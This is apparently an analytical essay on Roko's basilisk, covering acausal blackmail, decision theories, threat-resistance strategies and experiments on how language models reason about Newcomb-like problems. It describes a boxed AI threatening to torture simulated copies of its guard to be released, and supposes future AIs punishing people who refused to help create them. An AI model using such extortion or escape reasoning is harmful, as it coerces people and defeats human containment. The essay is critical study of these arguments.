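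The person's knowledge of the AI matters here, not the AI's knowledge of the person. The AI is in the position of the contestant in Newcomb's problem, and the person is in the position of the predictor. The AI gains nothing by understanding the person better if the person does not understand the AI.

A dog owner may know for certain that her dog will hide under the bed when she takes the travel crate out of the cupboard. The dog hides whether she plans to drive to the vet or to the beach, because it cannot tell which. Even if she understood the dog ten times better, it still would not know where she was going, so she could not get it to hide less by deciding to go to the beach.

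The AI could also choose to behave as a frightened person had imagined, for example by imitating a vengeful machine described in an old forum post. The description would then be accurate, but its author would have written it anyway, so the AI's choice would not have brought it any more help.

### The claim that the basilisk may work on humans

A later post on LessWrong takes the opposite view, arguing that the community's reasons for dismissing the basilisk are inconclusive and that the argument may already apply to some people. The post replaces Roko's benevolent AI with one whose only goal is to exist in as many possible worlds as it can.

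According to the post, a person and a future AI can both consider whether the AI would benefit from torturing people who did not help create it, and each imagines the other considering the same question. If the answer is yes, the person expects torture and helps, the AI benefits from its policy, and both can confirm that the answer was right. The post says that this avoids Yudkowsky's objection about knowledge. The person needs to understand only the argument, which is short enough for a human to follow, because most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on this decision.

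This is partly right, because predicting one decision can be much easier than understanding the mind that makes it. A chess player who sees that the strongest program in the world can checkmate her in one move can predict that move without knowing how the program works. The calculation above also needed only modest accuracy.

The chess player can predict the move because everything relevant to it is on the board, but the future AI's decision depends on more than the short argument contains. According to the post, torture might use too many of the AI's resources, friendlier superintelligences elsewhere in the universe might attack an AI that tortured people, rival AIs might make conflicting threats, and advanced minds might share norms against extortion. The author writes "I don't know the answer" about whether the AI's gains would outweigh the risk from friendlier superintelligences. The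 AI would have to answer such questions before it settled on a policy, so a person who cannot answer them has not reproduced its decision, even if both have considered the same argument.

The supposed verification also works for either answer. Even according to the post, "no" could confirm itself too. If people expect no punishment and the AI never punishes, they were right, and the AI has used no resources on punishment. Similarly, a tourist who knows only that everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road cannot work out which side it is, because either would make sense once everyone had adopted it. She needs evidence from the country itself, and there is no such evidence about an AI that does not yet exist.

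A defender could answer that an AI following UDT would prefer "yes", because it gets more help if people foresee punishment. That holds only if people's forecasts track its policy, which is the point in dispute. The person would be reasoning that the AI will punish because their forecast tracks its policy, and that their forecast tracks its policy because they have correctly worked out that it will punish. This reasoning is circular but consistent, and someone who is wrong about the AI could reason the same way.

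The post's evidence for "yes" is that many people remain deeply disturbed by the basilisk despite elaborate arguments against it. This is evidence that *s* is high, at least among readers of such posts. It is equally evidence that *f* is high, since nobody has suggested that these people would feel better if the AI were going to be merciful. If arguments about what an AI would do don't change their fear, it is unlikely to depend on what the AI will actually do.

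The author also considers an AI that works through the whole argument as a human would, in a sealed-off part of its mind, and then ignores the conclusion. The author replies that under theories like functional decision theory (FDT), the same reasoning determines both what the person thinks is rational and what is rational for the AI. If the AI can rationally ignore the conclusion, the person was wrong to accept it. That seems correct, and people often make such mistakes.

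No single objection to the basilisk is conclusive, as the post says. But the more carefully a person thinks about the basilisk, the more unknowns they find in the AI's decision, and each one makes it harder for them to predict the AI's policy. This counts against the post's suggestion that a rational person who had thought about the basilisk in depth would try to speed up the development of AI, because no probability of sufficiently terrible torture is small enough to ignore.

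### Tests of AI systems on Newcomb-like problems

In another discussion of the basilisk on LessWrong, a commenter suggested studying whether a computer program can be acausally blackmailed, because its reasoning would have to be explicit. Researchers have at least begun to test how AI systems reason about problems like Newcomb's. Most of this work is on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

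The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of decision theory questions for AI models in 2024. They found that models with a better understanding of decision theory, and more capable models generally, were more likely to favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, the dataset is now called DTBench and contains 537 multiple-choice questions. 407 of them test ability and have correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no agreed answer.

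*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the ability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. Current models can therefore work out very reliably what follows in situations that involve copies and predictors. The same researchers also test how well models judge arguments about philosophy and AI risk, and even the best models remain well below the estimated maximum. A future AI would need this kind of judgement to decide which decision theory to follow.

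Results on models' attitudes to decision theories give Roko's argument some support. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to have attitudes "more favorable to EDT" (evidential decision theory). When a researcher asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each chose functional decision theory (FDT) all 100 times. FDT is one of the theories under which an AI with a reliable record of a person's refusal might still punish that person.

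These attitudes are weak evidence of whether a model would punish anyone. One of the people behind DTBench has pointed out that EDT and FDT give the same answers to nearly all its questions, but the two theories differ on whether an AI should punish someone it already knows refused. Only a few questions test whether a model would stick to a policy after learning something that made the policy disadvantageous, and the team is considering adding more. A model's stated preference for FDT may also just repeat a view that is popular on websites in its training data.

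An informal test posted on LessWrong in early 2026 suggests that models do not always apply the decision theories they seem to favour. Seven models, all since superseded, chose one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then asked whether they would still do so if the opaque box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend taking both, but only two models switched. Grok 4 calculated that taking both boxes was worth about $20 more but still took one.

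Training can also change a model's attitudes. In another experiment from 2026, a researcher trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training scored each attempt by the average points its choice would earn against other attempts in the same group. Defecting attempts never scored below the group's average, so the training rewarded defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from one only EDT supports to one only CDT supports, and two changed the other way. Companies are unlikely to train their models on exactly these games, and the researcher did not know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Still, a future AI's decision theory may depend on training details like these, which people forecasting its behaviour years in advance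 cannot know.

Kundu and colleagues studied something closer to tracking by putting nine models into a prisoner's dilemma and telling each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%.

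Kundu and colleagues explain this behaviour with a number *b*, the chance that the other player would change its move if you changed yours. The players are independent if *b* is 0, as in ordinary game theory, and behave like exact copies if *b* is 1. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players get $1,000 if both defect and $1,000,000 if both cooperate. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating can expect *b* × $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so switching is worthwhile whenever *b* is above 0.001. *b* has much the same role as *s* − *f*, which is how much a person's forecast would change if the AI's policy changed.

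A similarity score is not necessarily a good measure of *b*. Two programs that always defect make the same choice every time, but rewriting one to cooperate would not change what the other does. Many of the models nevertheless treated the score as the probability that the other player would do as they did, so, like the frightened donors, they acted on a connection that might not have existed. The source of the score made little difference to them. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to random scores, and when models judged how similar another model's reasoning was to their own, they consistently rated it as very similar.

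The models also differed greatly from one another. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, usually because it regarded the other player as a separate agent whose choice it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when told that the other player was 80% similar, but never when told that the other player was an exact match. The 70% is a rough figure because each decision had only ten samples, but this pattern would have been hard to predict from decision theory alone. People can question Claude Haiku 4.5 as often as they like, and the game is one of the simplest in decision theory, whereas Roko's donors would have had to predict the behavior of a machine that nobody had designed.

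## Whether a threatened person should give in

A person who could predict the future AI perfectly might still refuse to help it. Punishing refusers leaves the AI worse off if too few of the people who foresee the punishment give in, so even people who know a great deal about the AI can make themselves poor targets by predictably refusing.

Shopkeepers face a similar choice when a gang demands protection money. Suppose a gang asks every shop for $2,000 a year and burns down the shops that don't pay. If the whole town knows that one shopkeeper never pays, a gang leader who only wants money will leave her alone, because he would have to buy petrol and risk arrest to burn down her shop, and he would get nothing for it.

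Her policy of refusing protects her only if the leader's decision depends on it. If he has told his men to burn every shop that doesn't pay, without considering which owners are likely to refuse, she loses her shop by refusing. If a fire costs her $100,000, refusing is better than paying only if it leads to a fire less than once in 50 years. The greater the harm is compared with the demand, the more reliably a refusal has to deter the threatener.

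### A blackmailer who predicts the answer

Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail case to argue for functional decision theory (FDT). A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once started, the program sends the victim a letter explaining the situation, and it stops only if the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay after receiving the letter. Her predictions are always right.

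A victim who follows either causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) pays, because the program is already running when she reads the letter and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this and therefore starts the program. Before the letter arrived, either victim would have spent some money on a binding commitment to refuse.

A victim who follows FDT compares what would happen if her way of deciding led her to pay on reading such a letter with what would happen if it led her to refuse. If she would pay, the blackmailer would predict this and start the program, and she would lose $1,000. If she would refuse, the blackmailer would predict that and not start it, and she would lose nothing. She therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer predicts this, no letter comes.

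If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse ever gets a letter, so nobody is ever in the odd position of refusing on the grounds that the letter in their hand would never have arrived. The harder case is a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Out of 10,000 such people, nine get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, an average loss of $900 per person across the 10,000. People who would pay always get a letter and lose $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to one of the nine, who knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000.

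FDT sometimes recommends giving in to a threat. In this example, paying becomes the better policy once the blackmailer is wrong more than 0.1% of the time, because the average loss from refusing then exceeds $1,000. (The paper says that the victim pays at an error rate of 0.011%, presumably a misprint for 0.11%.) FDT would advise paying a blackmailer who was right about 99% of refusers, even though she would be a very good judge of character.

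### Paying for good news

EDT can also lead an agent to pay someone who has not threatened it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example called *Evidential Blackmail*. A stock-trading AI has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. She has also read the AI's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message.

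She sends the message in two situations: if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. In the message, she explains this and asks for the money. An AI that follows EDT pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there must be no scandal and it loses only $100 million, but if it refuses, there must be a scandal and it loses $150 million.

Paying does not prevent a scandal. Before the researcher finds out the truth, an AI that would pay has a 99.6% chance of losing $100 million to her and a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million to a scandal, an expected loss of $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is $0.6 million. The AI that would refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, but a scandal is equally likely for both AIs.

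CDT recommends refusing because paying cannot affect the scandal. FDT also recommends refusing, since a different decision would change only who gets the message. The tickle defence rescues EDT in the smoking case but not here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, in a version of the problem with termites instead of a scandal, an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

A donor would make the same mistake by giving money because giving is a good sign that the future AI will be kind. Roko's threat is different, because the AI is supposed to punish people *for* refusing. If such an AI will exist, helping prevents the punishment, just as paying the blackmailer stops her program.

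### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the advice about blackmail in Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) "insane". In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because someone who would refuse probably wouldn't have received the demand. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the demand has arrived, because the person can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

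FDT recommends refusing to pay only if the blackmailer very rarely threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she must threaten fewer than one in a million of them. If she threatens one in 10,000, refusing costs $100 on average, so FDT recommends paying the dollar. But Schwarz can make his imaginary blackmailer as reliable as he likes, so his objection still stands.

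Defenders of FDT reply that its followers do better overall. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the situations in which they do worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare otherwise. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents. But he would rather test a theory by how well its followers do in many different decision problems, however they came to face them, and on that test CDT usually does better. He concedes that he cannot prove his test is the right one. The dispute resembles the one between Gauthier and Parfit about threats, which is also about whether a useful policy makes it rational to follow it after it has failed.

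Another reply, from a discussion on LessWrong, is that someone reading the letter might only be the version of the victim that the blackmailer imagines when making her prediction, in which case refusing would save the real victim. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. That seems reasonable for most people, at least if the blackmailer's predictions don't involve creating conscious copies of them.

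Schwarz's other main objection is that FDT relies on an impossible supposition. FDT treats an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, and a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. To consider a different decision, the agent must suppose that this fact is false. But in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If FDT in fact recommends refusing, then supposing that it recommends paying would let the victim conclude that the blackmailer leaves her alone, or that the letter contains a round square.

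Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar difficulty. If the world is deterministic, an agent can take only one action, yet CDT tells it to imagine taking others. This reply only partly succeeds. If a man didn't pay a blackmailer, supposing that he did involves no contradiction, unlike supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Theories of how to reason about what he might have done are also much better developed than theories of how to reason about mathematical impossibilities. Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses, which involves no impossibility. A person can also decide to become someone who refuses threats without having any view about mathematical functions. The objection therefore counts more against FDT as a formal theory than against refusing to pay.

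Schwarz also imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that. An AI that punished people for the sake of its own creation would likewise be making sacrifices for something that had already happened.

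Schwarz says a simpler way to design an agent that refuses blackmail is to change what it cares about. A proud man might rather lose his reputation and see his blackmailer exposed too than give in. Under CDT he should then refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this has no reason to approach him. Suppose the future AI's punishment is a loss of 100 and helping it is a loss of 2. Someone who would also lose more than 98 in self-respect by helping a torturer would refuse under CDT, even if they were certain that refusing would lead to punishment.

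### Threateners who ignore refusals

If a target can gain by always refusing to give in, a threatener might also gain by always punishing refusal. Suppose the person and the future AI can each predict the other's policy. The person either gives in to an AI that would punish them or refuses regardless. The AI either punishes everyone who refuses or spares those on whom a threat would never have worked.

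| The person's policy | The AI's policy | Utility for the person | Utility for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | Punishes all refusers | −2 | 10 |
| Gives in | Spares people who would always refuse | −2 | 10 |
| Always refuses | Spares people who would always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuses | Punishes all refusers | −100 | −1 |

The AI does best by sparing a person who is certain to refuse, and the person does best by giving in if the AI is certain to punish refusers. Each wants the other to back down, but if neither does, they get the worst result in the table. The payoffs don't determine which of them should back down.

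In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds several common arguments for this unconvincing. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflicts involving AI, cites his article in support of the symmetry objection. The commenter accepts that some considerations might favour the targets, such as an agreement among them to refuse together, but thinks others might favour the threateners.

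One way to try to break the symmetry is to ask why the threatener is stubborn. In the LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin advises people to treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. When a commenter objected that a driver should surely swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her, Samin replied that she should swerve if the boulder is natural, but not if somebody became a boulder, or sent one, because they expected drivers to swerve. This is sensible advice for discouraging people from rolling boulders at drivers, but a threatener could apply the same test to the driver. She became stubborn in order to influence the people who roll boulders, so by that test they should ignore her stubbornness too.

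If neither side has a better claim to be stubborn, each might try to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. They don't care whether someone acted maliciously to leave them with their current options. Such an agent gives in to anyone who has already made a firm enough commitment, so the others want to commit as soon as possible. Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous, because two agents who make incompatible commitments before learning about each other's could both end up carrying out threats that neither wanted to carry out.

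Whether an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid this is still in dispute. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author later reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might prevent a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

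### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a compromise between always giving in and never giving in. He explains it with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who accepts every offer will tend to get very low ones. Someone who rejects everything below $5 encourages fair offers, but gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4, perhaps because they honestly disagree about what is fair.

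Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second player accepts an unfair offer with a probability that makes it slightly less profitable for the proposer, on average, than a fair one. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives the example of a proposer who wants to keep $6 out of $10. If the second player accepts with a probability of 5/6, the proposer gets 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, the same as from an equal split, so the second player accepts with a slightly lower probability. For a proposer who wants to keep $9, the limit is 5/9, because 9 × 5/9 is also 5. The second player still accepts most $4 offers, and the proposer can't gain on average by making an unfair offer.

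The proposer also cannot gain by committing to an offer. Someone who has sworn never to offer more than $4 faces the same 5/6 limit as someone who offers $4 without a commitment, and would have done better to offer $5. The rule is an attractive answer to commitment races because it removes the reward for committing first to an unfair demand, and usually avoids disaster if someone does so anyway.

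Samin's post applies the rule to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. Suppose the fair result is worth 2 to each driver. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, which is less than 2. A small chance of refusal is enough to make the threat worse than the fair result because a crash would be so bad for the threatener.

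All these calculations start from a figure for what is fair. In the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky uses the *Shapley value*, which divides a gain according to what each participant contributes. Neither player can get anything without the other, so each should have half. The rule works even if the proposer disagrees with this figure, but disagreements waste money. A proposer who sincerely believes he deserves $9 will have slightly more than four in nine of his offers rejected. If the second player thinks the proposer deserves only $1, she accepts even an equal split less than one time in five.

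People who met often might gradually agree on what was fair, but this could allow exploitation again. Samin thinks that if aliens keep rejecting adults' offers, the adults should probably not revise their idea of fairness in response. Second chances cause a similar problem. If the second player accepts a $1 offer half the time, and otherwise gets a new offer of $5 and accepts it, the proposer ends up with $7 on average. To prevent this, the second player might have to reject later offers that she would otherwise have been glad to accept.

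In *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that quotes him, Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived his rule from first principles. The rule is a reasonable proposal for what agents might agree to do, but that doesn't prove a superintelligence would follow it.

### Telling threats from offers

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, though he admitted that he could not yet prove this formally. Following this advice requires a way to tell trades from blackmail, since most agreements have unpleasant consequences for anyone who breaks them. A person who refused everything of the form "do this, or you will be worse off" could not rent a flat or take out a loan.

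In many cases it is easy to tell whether someone is making a threat. A bank gains by repossessing a house, as a landlord does by keeping a deposit, but a blackmailer gains nothing by publishing a secret that also incriminates her. In *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, Yudkowsky suggests comparing what the parties would do if they "had never heard of each other". One party is making a threat if it proposes that, unless the other complies, it will do something that leaves both worse off than they would have been in that case.

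The post discusses a difficult case from the 2024 American presidential election. Some Muslim voters in Michigan were angry with the Democrats for supporting Israel and planned to vote for Donald Trump, although they knew he supported Israel even more. They hoped this would make the Democrats work harder for their votes in future. Yudkowsky thinks voting for Trump would be carrying out a threat, because it would hurt both the voters and Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and the voters would have no reason to do it if she could not respond.

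His test has less clear implications for staying at home. Voters who had never heard of Harris would not have voted for her, so by staying at home they would only be declining an offer, like a player who turns down $4 in the ultimatum game. But if Harris could not respond to anything they did, they would vote for her as the better of the two candidates. Compared with that, staying at home hurts both sides, which makes it a threat. Yudkowsky suggested that the voters might support Harris only with a certain probability if she offered them too little. This is a fair response to a bad offer under the first comparison, but mild extortion under the second.

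He described this concept of a threat as "not theoretically solid", and the example supports that judgment. Two agents could both have a policy of accepting fair offers and refusing threats, and still end up in conflict because they disagreed about what would have happened without any bargaining.

### Whether the future AI's threat needs an answer

If the future AI could not have made its threat credible, a person can refuse to help without relying on FDT, a reputation for stubbornness or a rule about fair shares, because there is no punishment to avoid. Refusing is also the right choice under CDT. Schwarz would have no reason to disagree, because his objection is about someone who will certainly be ruined unless they pay. Roko's donors had received no letter, and nobody had started a program that only their money could stop.

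The disputes matter if the person is more like Alice, who has read Bob's code and knows that he will run. For her, reading the code is like receiving the blackmailer's letter. Under CDT, she should give in. Under FDT, it may be right for her to refuse, provided that whoever wrote the code would have written it differently for someone who refused. If the programmer would have made Bob punish her anyway, refusing does not protect her, just as it does not protect the shopkeeper when the gang leader never asks who will pay.

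A person deciding whether to help build an AI has an advantage over most targets of threats because they act first. The AI may one day have a record of their refusal, but they cannot see what the AI does before they decide. If the AI is willing to adjust to what it learns, a person who refuses has already won the commitment race. Acting first would not help against an AI that chose its policy without taking the record into account, as an updateless agent might. That choice would depend on how people like them generally respond to threats, so a widespread habit of refusing would still count in their favour.

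Yudkowsky's rule gives an idea of how often the person would have to refuse. If they give in with probability *p*, a credible threat is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 to the AI. If they owe the AI nothing, they should help with a probability just below 1/11, which makes this value slightly negative. If a fair contribution would be worth 5 to the AI, the limit rises to 6/11. A benevolent AI that prevents 150,000 deaths a day might well think that people owed it something, so the disagreement about fairness would matter a good deal. If the AI punished refusers regardless, a person who helped with probability 1/11 would have an expected utility of about −91, compared with −2 for simply helping.

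But these figures are invented. Nobody knows what a future AI would gain from a person's help or lose by punishing them, and Samin's post recommends not giving in at all to threats of that kind.

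## Versions of the argument that need no influence on the past

In the versions discussed so far, the AI punishes people to make them help. But a person can fear punishment without believing in that motive. They might already be a copy running inside the AI's computer, or other frightened people might build a punishing AI on purpose. The AI might also like punishing people. And someone who finds all this unlikely may still think that a small chance of torture is reason enough to help. In each case the punishment would follow a refusal through ordinary causes, so the objection that an AI cannot change the past is not enough.

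### The person as a copy

In *The AI in a box boxes you*, a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, researchers have confined an AI to a computer, where it can only talk to its guard. It threatens to torture a million conscious copies of him unless he lets it out. When the guard answers that he doesn't care about copies, the AI says that it made them five minutes ago, and that every one of them remembers his life and is having this conversation. It asks how sure he is that he is the one outside the computer.

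Suppose there are *N* copies and one original, and none of them can tell which he is. If each possibility is equally likely, the guard's chance of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1), which is one half with one copy and 99.9999% with a million. If letting the AI out has a utility of −2 for him and torture has a utility of −100, refusing has an expected utility of −50 with one copy and almost −100 with a million. He doesn't need an unusual decision theory to worry about this, because if he is a copy, the torture would come after his refusal and be caused by it.

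The calculation assumes that he should treat all *N* + 1 possibilities as equally likely. The philosopher Elga defends this assumption in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* with a story about Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, tells him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that it will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and that he ought to surrender.

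His argument for equal chances uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Let *a* be the probability that Al should give, on waking, to being Al. The coin has no effect on the duplication, so the probability that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1*a*, and the probability that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.9(1 − *a*). Now suppose the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Elga thinks that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, and should still put heads at 10%. That requires

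0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

which is true only if *a* is one half.

Critics have called this circular. If Al had been 90% sure of being Al, he would have learned something about the coin by waking up, so only someone who already accepts equal chances should agree that he learns nothing. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the odds are even.

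These objections don't help Armstrong's guard much. With the payoffs above, refusing is the better choice only if he is more than 98% sure that he is the original, and the criticisms don't justify that much confidence.

A restriction in Elga's own principle helps the guard more. The principle applies only to people in the same possible world, so he can use it to divide his confidence *if* the copies exist, but not to work out how likely they are to exist. (Elga calls the unrestricted principle absurd, since it would have everyone take seriously the idea that they are a brain in a vat.) Suppose the guard thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has done what it claims. His chance of being a copy is then about 1%, whether the AI claims a thousand copies or a trillion. He loses 1 on average by refusing and 2 by opening the box. A larger *N* cannot raise his chance of being a copy above 1%, unless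 having his experiences is itself evidence that the copies exist.

### What the AI gains from copies

Armstrong's AI exists now, and the guard has something it wants. Its threat is therefore an ordinary one, and it could make the threat more credible by committing itself to carrying it out. But only the original guard can open the real box, so the copies are useful to the AI only if he believes they exist. He cannot look inside the computer, so unless the AI can prove its claim, it would get the same result by lying and making no copies. Dr. Evil is worse off than the guard in this respect because he knows that the message is true.

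Roko's AI has even less to gain. By the time it can copy the people who heard about it, they have already helped or refused, and a copied donor's money goes only to a copied charity. If punishing a copy uses resources and the copy's help is worth nothing to the AI, the AI does best by making no copies. A person who fears being a copy has a good reason to help if they are one, but the AI had no reason to put them in that position. The causal objection therefore still applies, but to the copying rather than the punishing.

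The AI might run copies for other purposes, such as learning how humans respond to threats before it dealt with living ones. But an AI doing research would presumably vary the conditions, and some copies would suffer for helping. It would also have trouble copying people who died long ago. Elga's principle covers only people whose apparent memories and experiences match exactly, and a reconstruction from old emails would lack everyday memories that the person never wrote down.

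So the simulation version must also assume that an AI will make many accurate copies of people and punish the ones who refuse to help, even though the copies' help is worthless to it. The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* offers evidence for such copies and a motive for making them.

The evidence is that one is thinking about the question at all. The post assumes that in the ordinary world, about one person in 10,000 ever wonders whether to help create observers who will suffer if they refuse to do the same. In the other world, people who decided to help have filled the universe with copies who are all wondering about this. One is therefore 10,000 times as likely to have that thought in the second world as in the first. Someone who had given the second world a chance of one in a million should raise it to about 1%. Someone who had started at one in 100,000 should raise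 it to about 9%, which is more than enough to make helping worthwhile at the usual payoffs.

This argument proves too much, as the post partly acknowledges. By the same reasoning, a woman wondering whether her tomatoes need water could conclude that the universe is full of simulated gardeners. The factor of 10,000 also applies to a universe filled with copies who will suffer if they *help*, so it doesn't show which answer is safer. The post's author raised another doubt in the comments. Each world contains exactly one observer who is oneself, and if observers are counted that way, the existence of many similar observers is not evidence of anything.

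The suggested motive is that an agent might make copies of the refusers and punish them because it fears that it is a copy itself, and that whoever is running it will punish it if it doesn't. Nobody in this chain is trying to change the past. But a commenter pointed out that a frightened agent would try to please its own supposed simulator, and that doing so probably wouldn't involve people who died long ago. For the motive to work, the agent would have to fear punishment specifically for failing to punish them.

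### People who build the AI because they are afraid

Fear can sustain itself without any simulations. Suppose ten people are each deciding whether to help build an AI that will punish everyone who refused. They can finish it if at least six of them help. Helping costs 2, and a refuser loses 100 if the AI comes into existence. What each person should do depends on the other nine:

| How many of the other nine help | Result of helping | Result of refusing |
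|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −2, and no AI | 0, and no AI |
| 5 | −2, and the AI exists | 0, and no AI |
| 6 to 9 | −2, and the AI exists | −100, and the AI exists |

If nobody helps, everyone gets 0, and a person who helped alone would lose 2. If everybody helps, everyone gets −2, and a person who refused would lose 100. Both outcomes are therefore stable (each is a Nash equilibrium), but all ten people prefer the one in which nobody helps.

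Helping is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than a 2% chance that at least six of the others will help. If a person guesses that each of the others has a 25% chance of helping, independently, the chance that six or more help is about 1%, and the person should refuse. If the guess is 30%, the chance is about 2.5%, and the person should help. If everyone in the group guesses 30%, they could all help and build the AI, even though each of them thinks it will almost certainly never exist.

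A bank run works in a similar way. Depositors would all rather leave their money in the bank, but they rush to withdraw it because they expect the others to. In 1995 the philosopher Nick Land coined the word *hyperstition* for an idea that becomes real in this way, and people have since applied the term to Roko's basilisk.

In this version, causes come before their effects as usual. People's expectations lead them to build the AI, and they design it to punish. The AI needs no reason of its own to do so, because its builders chose its policy. The argument then depends on whether enough people expect enough others to take part.

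There is very little sign of this. In the discussion of *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one commenter thought that nobody had changed what they invested in AI because of the basilisk. The commenter had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely, but neither had got the idea from Roko. Such a reward is also a hypothetical incentive, but it gives nobody a reason to design an AI that tortures people.

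The builders would also have to include the punishment deliberately. Someone who helps only to be safe doesn't need it, since a harmless AI would leave them alone too. A group with enough control over the design to make the AI punish refusers could also make it spare them. The punishment is likely to stay in the plan only if each builder thinks the rest insist on it, or if a few actually want it.

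The group can escape quite easily if five of the ten refuse publicly and everyone believes them. At most five people can then help, which is too few to create the AI, so the remaining five have no reason to help either. In the real world nobody knows how many people it would take, and those who refuse may live in different countries from those who don't, but the same reasoning applies. Telling people that everyone else is frightened makes the bad outcome more likely, even if meant as a warning.

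### An AI that values retribution

An AI might also punish refusers because it values punishing them. Suppose it values the punishment at 3 and still loses 1 by carrying it out. After a refusal it gets 2 by punishing and 0 by not punishing, so it should punish according to both causal decision theory (CDT) and the rival theories. Since the AI gains by carrying out the harm, this is not really a threat.

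Much of what might protect someone from a threat would not work against this AI. A reputation for refusing would not deter it, because it doesn't punish people to make them help. It also doesn't matter whether anyone could have predicted its policy. If the AI will exist and be able to reach a person, that person has an ordinary reason to avoid offending it.

The argument must explain how an AI would come to have retributive values, because they do not follow from premise 1, that the AI would have preferred to exist sooner. A man can wish that he had been born ten years earlier without hating the people who delayed his parents' wedding. An AI with retributive values might also resent people who built it carelessly or mistreated earlier AIs, and some of them would be people who had helped create it.

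Somebody could build in the desire for revenge on purpose, as the frightened builders do, or it might arise by accident during training. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about murderous computers and much discussion of Roko's basilisk. Writing about a vengeful AI could then help to cause one, and the influence would run forwards in time from the writer to the machine.

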